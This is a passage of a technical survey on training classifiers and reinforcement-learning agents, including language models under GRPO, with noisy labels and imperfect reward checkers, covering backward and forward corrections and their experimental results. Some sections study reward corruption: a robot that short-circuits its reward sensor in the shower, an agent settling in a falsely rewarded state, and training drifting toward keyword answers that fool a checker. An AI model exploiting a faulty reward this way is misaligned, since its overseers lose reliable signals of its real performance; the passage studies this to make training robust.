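They also show that a learner can sometimes do without the correction. If an example has label 1 with probability p, its noisy label is 1 with probability FPR + J·p, so p exceeds one half exactly when the noisy probability exceeds (1 + FPR − FNR)/2. With equal error rates this threshold is still one half, so a classifier trained on enough noisy data makes the right decisions without correction. With unequal rates, the learner only has to move the threshold or weight the two labels differently. On artificial data with 40% of labels corrupted, the methods reached over 88% accuracy.

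### Backward and forward correction

With more than two classes, the error rates form a matrix T. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i carries label j. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of using T.

Backward correction multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of T. For two classes, this is the unbiased loss derived above. Forward correction keeps the loss unchanged and applies the noise to the network's predictions. In the example, a predicted probability of 0.8 for the true label becomes 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 for the observed one, and the loss compares 0.66 with the observed label. The network learns to predict the clean label because only predictions of the clean label match the noisy data once T is applied.

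The guarantee for backward correction is stronger, since its average loss is right for every possible classifier. For forward correction, Patrini and colleagues prove only that the best classifier is the same as with clean labels. In practice, forward correction usually worked better. They trained image classifiers after changing labels to those of similar classes, such as cat to dog, with these test accuracies in percent:

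| Images and flip rate of the affected classes | No correction | Backward, T known | Forward, T known | Backward, T estimated | Forward, T estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), 60% | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 89.0 | 84.4 | 89.9 | 86.4 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 63.5 | 53.8 | 68.1 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 18.5 | 15.9 |

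The CIFAR results come from single runs with networks of 32 and 44 layers. At a 20% flip rate, backward correction with the true noise matrix did worse than no correction on both CIFAR datasets.

Patrini and colleagues suspect that inverting T causes numerical trouble, or that the loss changes shape and becomes harder to optimise. The formula for L₁ suggests a more specific problem. As a classifier becomes certain that an example has label 1, ℓ₀ grows without limit and L₁ falls toward minus infinity. A large network can therefore keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain of the labels it has memorised, including the wrong ones. Forward correction doesn't have this problem, because its loss can't fall below zero.

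In the last row, 60% of each class's labels are switched to one other class, so most labels are wrong. Forward correction with the true matrix still matched the network's 68.5% on clean labels. The one-half threshold applies when the error rates are unknown. When they are known, the matrix only has to be invertible, which for two classes means that J isn't zero. Once its verdicts are reversed, a checker with a known J of −0.2 is as useful as one with a J of 0.2.

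### Where the error rates come from

The last two columns of the table show how much the results depend on knowing T. Patrini and colleagues estimate T from "perfect examples", which belong to their class with certainty. If an image is certainly a cat and a network trained on the noisy labels gives it a 30% chance of being labelled "dog", then 30% of cats have that label. The method fails if there are no such examples, or if the network can't model the noisy labels accurately. On CIFAR-100, which has few images per class, having to estimate T removed almost all of the benefit when 60% of labels were flipped.

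It also requires every example in a class, such as cats, to have the same chance of a wrong label. If the error rates can differ from example to example, even unlimited noisy data can't identify them. Suppose an example gets label 1 in 70% of repeated labellings. It may be a true 1 with a false negative rate of 30%, a true 0 with a false positive rate of 70%, or an ambiguous case with no errors. All three produce the same data, so telling them apart requires an outside assumption or some clean labels.

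Errors of this kind can make a wrong rule fit better than the right one even when fewer than half the labels are wrong. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, both of which belong to the class. Item a makes up 10% of the data and has a wrong label 60% of the time. Item b makes up 90% and has a wrong label 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong and so disagree with the correct rule, but only 47.2% disagree with a rule that accepts only b. More data makes a learner more confident in the wrong rule. The error rate therefore has to be below one half for each item, not just on average. Similarly, a checker with a high average J can still have a negative J on questions with a wrong answer key.

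Patrini and colleagues also tested correction on real errors, using one million clothing photographs with unreliable labels. They calculated T from 50,000 images that also had clean labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, while training on the 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2%. Fine-tuning the forward-corrected network on the clean images gave 80.4%, but they didn't fine-tune an uncorrected network for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the correction contributed. The small gain from correction alone may mean the real errors depended on the image and not only on its class.

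Neural networks can partly overcome wrong labels without any correction, because they tend to fit patterns that many examples share before they memorise individual errors. Yang and colleagues relied on this tendency when they repaired answer keys early in training. The theorems above don't cover it, since they concern the best classifier for a given loss and not the order in which a network learns. The tendency offers little protection against errors that follow a simple pattern, because a network may learn that pattern just as early.

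### Noisy rewards before language models

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, carried the inversion over to rewards. Their confusion matrix C gives the probability that each true reward appears as each observed one. Multiplying the list of possible rewards by the inverse of C gives surrogate rewards, which equal the true reward on average. For rewards of 0 and 1, the surrogates are

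- (1 − FPR)/J for an observed 1
- −FPR/J for an observed 0

With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, an observed 1 counts as 1.29 and an observed 0 as −0.14. (Used alone, this substitution has no effect under GRPO, whose normalisation cancels any shift or rescaling that all the answers share.)

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, still converges to the best policy with surrogate rewards. The number of samples needed rises by a factor of at most about 1/det(C)². For two reward levels the determinant is J, so the factor is 1/J², as in classification. With many levels, the bound is too loose to be useful. For example, if 30% of readings are replaced by a random choice among 17 levels, the bound is about 90,000 times as many samples.

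One method estimates unknown error rates by collecting repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation, taking the most common value as the true one, and counting the deviations as errors. This works only if the true reward for that action and situation is always the same, because the method can't distinguish a truly random reward from a fixed reward with noise.

One test was CartPole, a game in which the player earns +1 for every step that a pole stays upright on a moving cart, up to 200. The noise turned some of these rewards into −1. At a noise level of 0.7, a deep Q-network scored 17 with noisy rewards, 186 with surrogates based on the known rates, and 189 with surrogates based on estimated rates. The correction matters so much here because the player controls the length of the game. If 70% of the rewards become −1, J is still positive, at 0.3, but each step earns −0.4 on average,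 so the best strategy is to drop the pole early. In verifiable-reward training, the baseline removes such a shift in the average reward.

The results on Atari games were less consistent. With 30% noise and estimated error rates, surrogate rewards raised PPO's combined score on five games by 80.8%, but about 70% of that increase came from one game, Carnival. The score barely changed on Phoenix and fell by more than a third on Seaquest. Each policy was trained with only three seeds. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) later extended the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

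### When no learner can recover the true reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study reward errors that depend on the agent's situation, or state. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always shows the maximum. Measuring the reward again doesn't help, because the error is the same each time.

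If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can learn the true reward. The proof pairs each world, with true rewards R between 0 and 1, with a mirror world in which the true rewards are 1 − R and the corruption reverses them before applying the original errors. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and therefore behaves the same way, so behavior that earns more true reward in one world earns less in the other. In classification, the assumption that fewer than half the labels are wrong rules out this kind of mirror image.

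An agent can perform badly even when only a few states have corrupt rewards. Suppose an agent can move freely among ten states, most of which offer good rewards, and knows that at most two of them give false readings. In the worst case, it still settles in a corrupt state and loses 0.9 of a possible reward of 1 at every step. This can happen even to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. The agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so no observation from another state can contradict an inflated reading.

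Recovering the true rewards becomes possible if the agent can observe a state's reward from other states. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is enough to observe each reward either from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2q states, at most q of which give false readings. In the second case, a majority vote is always right. For language models, the audits that Moya and colleagues added to a flawed checker resemble the reliable state. Several checkers could supply the majority vote, but only if most of them are right about each answer, and shared blind spots would prevent that.

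### Noise that changes with the learner

In Angluin and Laird's model, a reliable process chooses the examples and errors affect only the labels. In reinforcement learning, the policy's behaviour determines which examples it sees, so a fixed checker's error rates can drift during training.

This also makes measured error rates hard to compare. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that predicted whether code would pass. Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. They measured each judge's errors on the answers of the model it was training, so part of any difference between the judges' error rates could come from differences in those answers.

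A correction based on the original error rates can become almost useless as training changes those rates. In the earlier keyword example, training raises the share of wrong answers containing the keyword from 5% to 95%. Surrogate rewards based on the original rates then average 0.95 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones.

Updating the rates restores the right averages, but with J down to 0.05, the 1/J² factor in the data requirement is 400. The main problem is that, even with the right averages, a wrong answer with the keyword gets exactly the same reward as a correct answer, because a surrogate reward depends only on the checker's verdict. This is true for any matrix. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which applies this theory to language models, lets the error rates differ between questions but not between wrong answers to the same question. A correction would need information beyond the verdicts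 to separate the keyword answers from the correct ones.

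## Policy gradients corrected for reward noise

A researcher who knows a checker's error rates can adjust its rewards so that the average update equals the one that correct rewards would produce. But as long as J is positive, the average update already points in the right direction despite random errors, so if every question has the same error rates, the adjustment changes little besides the step size. In experiments, corrections have raised scores by up to 15.5 points with injected noise and up to 6.7 points with real reward models, though many of these results come from single runs. A correction didn't help models trained on wrong answer keys, where the errors depend on the question.

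### The backward correction

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapt two methods from the theory of noisy labels to policy gradients. Their backward correction uses the same surrogate rewards that Wang and colleagues used for Q-learning, replacing the observed reward r̃ with

r̂ = (r̃ − FPR)/J

In the earlier example, with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2 (so J = 0.7), an accepted answer counts as 1.286 and a rejected one as −0.143. The averages equal the true rewards:

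- Correct answers: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1
- Wrong answers: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0

A policy gradient multiplies each answer's reward by the direction that makes the answer more likely. The gradient is therefore right on average if the rewards are.

Single rewards become noisier, however. The corrected reward has a variance of FNR(1 − FNR)/J² for a correct answer and FPR(1 − FPR)/J² for a wrong one. With equal error rates, this gives:

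| Flip rate | J | Accepted answer counts as | Rejected answer counts as | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.15 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 2.45 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 4.97 |

At a flip rate of 45%, the average uncorrected reward differs by 0.1 between correct and wrong answers, while the noise in one reward is 0.497, about five times as large. Dividing by J enlarges both equally, so the correction can't make the updates more precise, but sampling more answers can.

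### The forward correction

The forward correction gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected answers a weight of FNR − 1. The average weights are

Correct answers: (1 − FNR)·FNR + FNR·(FNR − 1) = 0

Wrong answers: FPR·FNR + (1 − FPR)·(FNR − 1) = −J

With the error rates above, accepted answers get 0.2 and rejected ones get −0.8. Correct answers average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training therefore suppresses wrong answers, and the probability they lose goes to correct ones. The average update is J times the clean gradient. The FPR affects only the length of this update, so Cai and colleagues need to know only the FNR.

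The direction doesn't depend on knowing the FNR either. The forward weight equals r̃ − (1 − FNR), the observed reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from all the rewards leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. The forward weight also equals J(r̂ − 1), so the two corrections differ only by a shift and a change of scale.

The choice of constant affects the noise. At a pass rate of 25%, the mean squared weight is 0.475 with the forward correction and 0.199 with the average observed reward as the baseline. At a pass rate of 90%, they are almost equal, at 0.202 and 0.197. A fixed baseline of 1 − FNR is therefore a poor choice for hard questions, at least by this measure.

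Cai and colleagues report that the forward correction converges faster than the backward one and stays stable under heavier noise. Its smaller weights could explain the stability. At a flip rate of 45%, the forward weights are 0.45 and −0.55, while the backward weights are 5.5 and −4.5. A lower learning rate might stabilise the backward correction just as well.

If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the forward weights become 0 and −1, so the model learns only from rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* recommends learning this way when the checker's rejections are reliable. The self-judging model described earlier accepts most wrong answers. If its false negatives are negligible, J is about 0.1, and the backward correction would magnify every reward roughly tenfold.

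### What GRPO's normalisation cancels

Both corrections only shift and rescale the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation cancels them. Suppose a checker with the same error rates accepts one of eight answers. Each pair of numbers below gives the value for the accepted answer and then for the seven rejected ones:

| Reward | Before normalisation | After subtracting the group mean | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
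|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 and 0 | +0.875 and −0.125 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| Backward correction | 1.286 and −0.143 | +1.25 and −0.18 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| Forward correction | 0.2 and −0.8 | +0.875 and −0.125 | +2.65 and −0.38 |

Under Dr. GRPO, the forward correction has no effect either, but the backward correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J ≈ 1.43. If all questions share the same error rates, this is equivalent to raising the learning rate by 43%, except with Adam, which would cancel the factor. That equivalence fits the claim by Rad and colleagues that noise with a positive J mainly changes the speed of learning.

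Gupta and Joshi write that existing methods avoid the cancellation by applying their corrections after normalisation. If forward weights replace the normalised advantages, groups with identical rewards also affect training. In this example, eight rejected answers would each get a weight of −0.8, whereas GRPO would give each an advantage of zero.

Correcting the reward can change more than the step size if the reward competes with a term on a fixed scale. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, for example, applies a fixed penalty to answers without code. Flipping 40% of the test results shrinks their average signal to a fifth of its original size but leaves this penalty unchanged. Dividing the test reward by J would restore the balance between the two. Under Adam, dividing the rewards by J has the same effect as multiplying the strength β of a KL penalty by J.

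J can also differ between questions. Suppose it is 0.9 for questions with whole-number answers and 0.3 for questions with square roots. Under Dr. GRPO, the average update from a square-root question is then a third as strong as it would be if J were 0.9 for both. Dividing each question's rewards by its own J removes this imbalance, but it also magnifies the noise most where the checker is least reliable, so leaving the imbalance might be better. The benefit is clearer for questions with a negative J, where the division turns a harmful average update into a helpful one, but the researcher would have to know which questions those are.

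### Noise-corrected GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* corrects the rewards before normalisation, contrary to Gupta and Joshi's description, and then changes the normalisation itself. The method has three steps:

1. Set aside 20% of the training questions, with their correct answers. Spoil half of these answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to code, and count the checker's errors on both halves to estimate the FPR and FNR.
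2. Train on the remaining questions, replacing each observed reward with (r̃ − FPR)/J and subtracting the group mean.
3. For Dr. GRPO, use the result as the advantage. For GRPO, divide it by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct rewards would have had.

That estimate is the square root of

Z = V − [m·FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − m)·FPR(1 − FPR)]/J²

where m and V are the mean and sample variance of the group's corrected rewards. The term in brackets, divided by J², is the variance that checker errors add. Subtracting it makes Z equal the clean variance s(1 − s) on average.

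The paper proves that the corrected Dr. GRPO update equals the clean update on average. For GRPO, the corrected update equals the clean update multiplied by σ/√Z, where σ is the standard deviation of the clean rewards, so the two updates are close only when Z is close to σ².

The new divisor can change how much each question contributes to the update relative to the others. When 10% of rewards are flipped, uncorrected GRPO keeps 80% of the clean update for a question with a 50% pass rate, but only 50% for one with a 95% pass rate. An accurate Z would restore the full update in both cases, which changing the learning rate could not do because it scales every question's update by the same factor.

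Z is often very inaccurate in small groups. One of the reward models in the paper has an estimated FPR of 0.216 and an FNR of 0.324. If it accepts four of five answers, the formula gives Z ≈ −0.15, although a variance can't be negative. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive constant, and dividing by its square root could give this group far more influence than the others.

### Results with injected errors

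In the injected-noise experiments, the correction used the exact error rates. The losses without it appeared earlier in the discussion of single-answer flips. With it, final accuracy under Dr. GRPO was as follows, with the gain over uncorrected training in brackets:

| Model and test | Correct rewards | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 71.8 (+0.7) | 71.2 (+1.8) | 70.6 (+4.7) | 68.3 (+6.1) | 56.3 (+8.0) |
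| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 70.6 (+10.4) | 71.0 (+11.2) | 68.5 (+15.5) | 54.7 (+4.5) | 38.5 (+3.6) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | – | 43.3 (+3.6) | – | 39.1 (+4.9) | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | – | 51.7 (+0.7) | – | 53.0 (+0.5) | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | – | 45.2 (+5.7) | – | 31.6 (+6.7) | – |

The correction helped in all 16 settings, which would be unlikely by chance. But every question had the same error rates, so the correction only multiplied the advantages by 1/J. The gains suggest that these runs were sensitive to the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, or to the step size. An uncorrected run with a weaker penalty or a higher learning rate would test this, but the main experiments don't include one.

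Llama-3.2-1B scored higher when trained on corrected noisy rewards than on clean ones at three noise levels. *Noise-corrected GRPO* suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation, improving performance on new questions. However, the corrected update has the same average as the clean one, so any regularising benefit would have to come from the remaining noise. Variation between runs is at least as plausible an explanation for the higher scores.

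The GRPO experiments give an idea of how large that variation is. Some runs used corrected rewards but divided them by their own standard deviation. The paper shows that this is equivalent to ordinary GRPO, so these runs should differ from the uncorrected ones only by chance. Qwen3-0.6B had these accuracies on GSM8K:

| Source of errors | No correction | Corrected rewards, ordinary divisor | Corrected rewards, divisor √Z |
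|---|---|---|---|
| Injected, FPR 0.2 and FNR 0.1 | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM reward model | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM reward model | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

With the Llama reward model, the scores of two equivalent methods differ by 3.7 points. The paper attributes the lower score to correcting the rewards without changing the divisor, but its own proof rules this out. The full method beat no correction in all three comparisons, by 2.2 to 2.8 points, but each gain is smaller than the difference between the two equivalent methods.

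### Estimated error rates and real reward models

The more practical experiments replaced the answer key with a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. The researchers turned its scores into 0/1 rewards and estimated one pair of error rates for all questions. Accuracy with Dr. GRPO was:

| Task and reward model | Estimated FPR | Estimated FNR | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
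| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
| APPS (code), RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 0.24 | 9.0 → 10.5 | 8.6 → 8.7 |

The gains in mathematics range from 2.3 to 6.7 points. In code, one model gained 1.5 points and the other 0.1.

The calibration set was large enough for this purpose. To estimate J within a relative error δ, except with probability η, the paper requires at least

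2·ln(4/η)/(δ²J²)

correct answers and as many wrong ones. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, so a fifth of them gives about 747 of each. With 95% confidence, the estimate of J is then within 0.108 of its true value on such answers, a relative error of at most 24% for the first reward model and 18% for the second. Under Dr. GRPO, misjudging J by 20% changes the size of the reward term by about 20%, which is unlikely to matter much.

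A bigger problem is that the estimated rates may not apply to the answers the model writes in training. The calibration set contains reference answers and spoiled copies of them, but a model's own mistakes can look quite different. The training results don't fit the estimates well. Before correction, Qwen3-0.6B scored 72.6% with the Llama reward model, which has an estimated J of 0.46. With injected noise, it scored lower even though J was higher (65.9% at J = 0.5 and 71.1% at J = 0.8). AceMath has a higher estimated J than the Llama reward model, yet both language models learned less from it.

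The correction still works as a change of scale even if the estimate of J is wrong, so the gains don't show that the estimates were right. Estimating error rates from the model's own answers and updating them during training would address this.

### Rechecking rejected answers

Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR during training. Their main checker is rule-based and sometimes rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3. A small language model rechecks some of the rejected answers, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi.

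Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 answers and reject 600. The language model rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and finds that six are correct, which suggests about 60 wrongly rejected answers in total. If all the accepted answers are correct, there are about 460 correct answers, and the false negative rate (FNR) is 60/460 ≈ 13%.

This estimate depends on the second checker being strict. If it had the error rates given in the first section for a language model checker on MATH-500, it would accept about 232 of the 600 rejected answers in the example, and the estimated FNR would be 37%. The forward weights would change from 0.13 and −0.87 to 0.37 and −0.63.

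Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2 when false negatives depended on the answer's format, against 20.4 without correction. These errors follow a pattern, which makes them a harder test than random flips. With real checkers, the gains over the rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise also seems to have damaged other abilities, since Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions.

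The second checker could also correct the rewards directly. TinyV, which rechecks every rejected answer, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower, according to Gupta and Joshi. The setups differ, so these results don't show which approach is better. But a direct recheck restores the reward for a particular answer, whereas an estimated FNR only changes the weights of all answers.

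### Wrong answer keys

The forward correction was the gradient correction that failed in Zhu and Kang's test with 50% wrong labels. They also tested the variants Dr. GRPO, DAPO, TIS and SAPO. TIS corrects for differences between the software that samples answers and the software that trains the model, and SAPO replaces the fixed clip range with an adaptive one. None gained more than two points on every test, and none raised pass@k. On AIME, accuracy began to fall after about 400 steps with every algorithm.

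The forward correction assumes that an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. With wrong labels, it depends on the question. With an FNR of 0.5, the forward weights are:

| Label | Correct answers | Wrong answers that match the label | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.5 | – | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If the model writes the same number of correct answers to both kinds of question, the average weight of those answers is zero, as the derivation requires. But no single question gets the intended weights, and training still reinforces the mistake wherever the label is wrong. J is negative on these questions, so the right correction would reverse the rewards, but anyone who knew which labels were wrong could remove them instead.

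The overall FNR also need not equal the share of wrong labels. Suppose half the labels are wrong, and the model correctly answers 60% of the correctly labelled questions and 20% of the mislabelled ones. The FNR is then 25%, because a quarter of the model's correct answers are to mislabelled questions. It falls further as training replaces those correct answers with the wrong ones that the labels reward.

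Two details of the setup limit what the test shows about the algorithms. Zhu and Kang list GRPO's advantage calculation as a setting shared by all their mathematics runs. If they applied the forward weights before this calculation, the normalisation cancelled them and the run was plain GRPO. They also made only one update per batch of 64 questions, so the probability ratios stayed close to 1 and clipping rarely took effect. The results for DAPO and SAPO are therefore weak evidence on whether different clipping rules can help with wrong labels.

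The forward correction also failed on the human errors in database queries. With the noise rate set to 0.62, the share of faulty training items, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on corrected items. Models trained with plain GRPO scored 5.7 to 12.1 points below. On GPT-OSS-120B, the forward correction did significantly worse than plain GRPO.

Errors in code tests break the same assumption. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong programs every time they appear. Zhang trained models on the MBPP exercises with either the original tests or a stricter set. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on other problems differed by only 0.2 points. Natural false positives therefore did little harm in this case, so there was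 little for a correction to fix.

The errors were also concentrated in a few tasks. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives, and checking 16 sampled answers per task was enough to predict where false positives would occur. A single false positive rate for all tasks would be too low for those suites and too high for most of the others.
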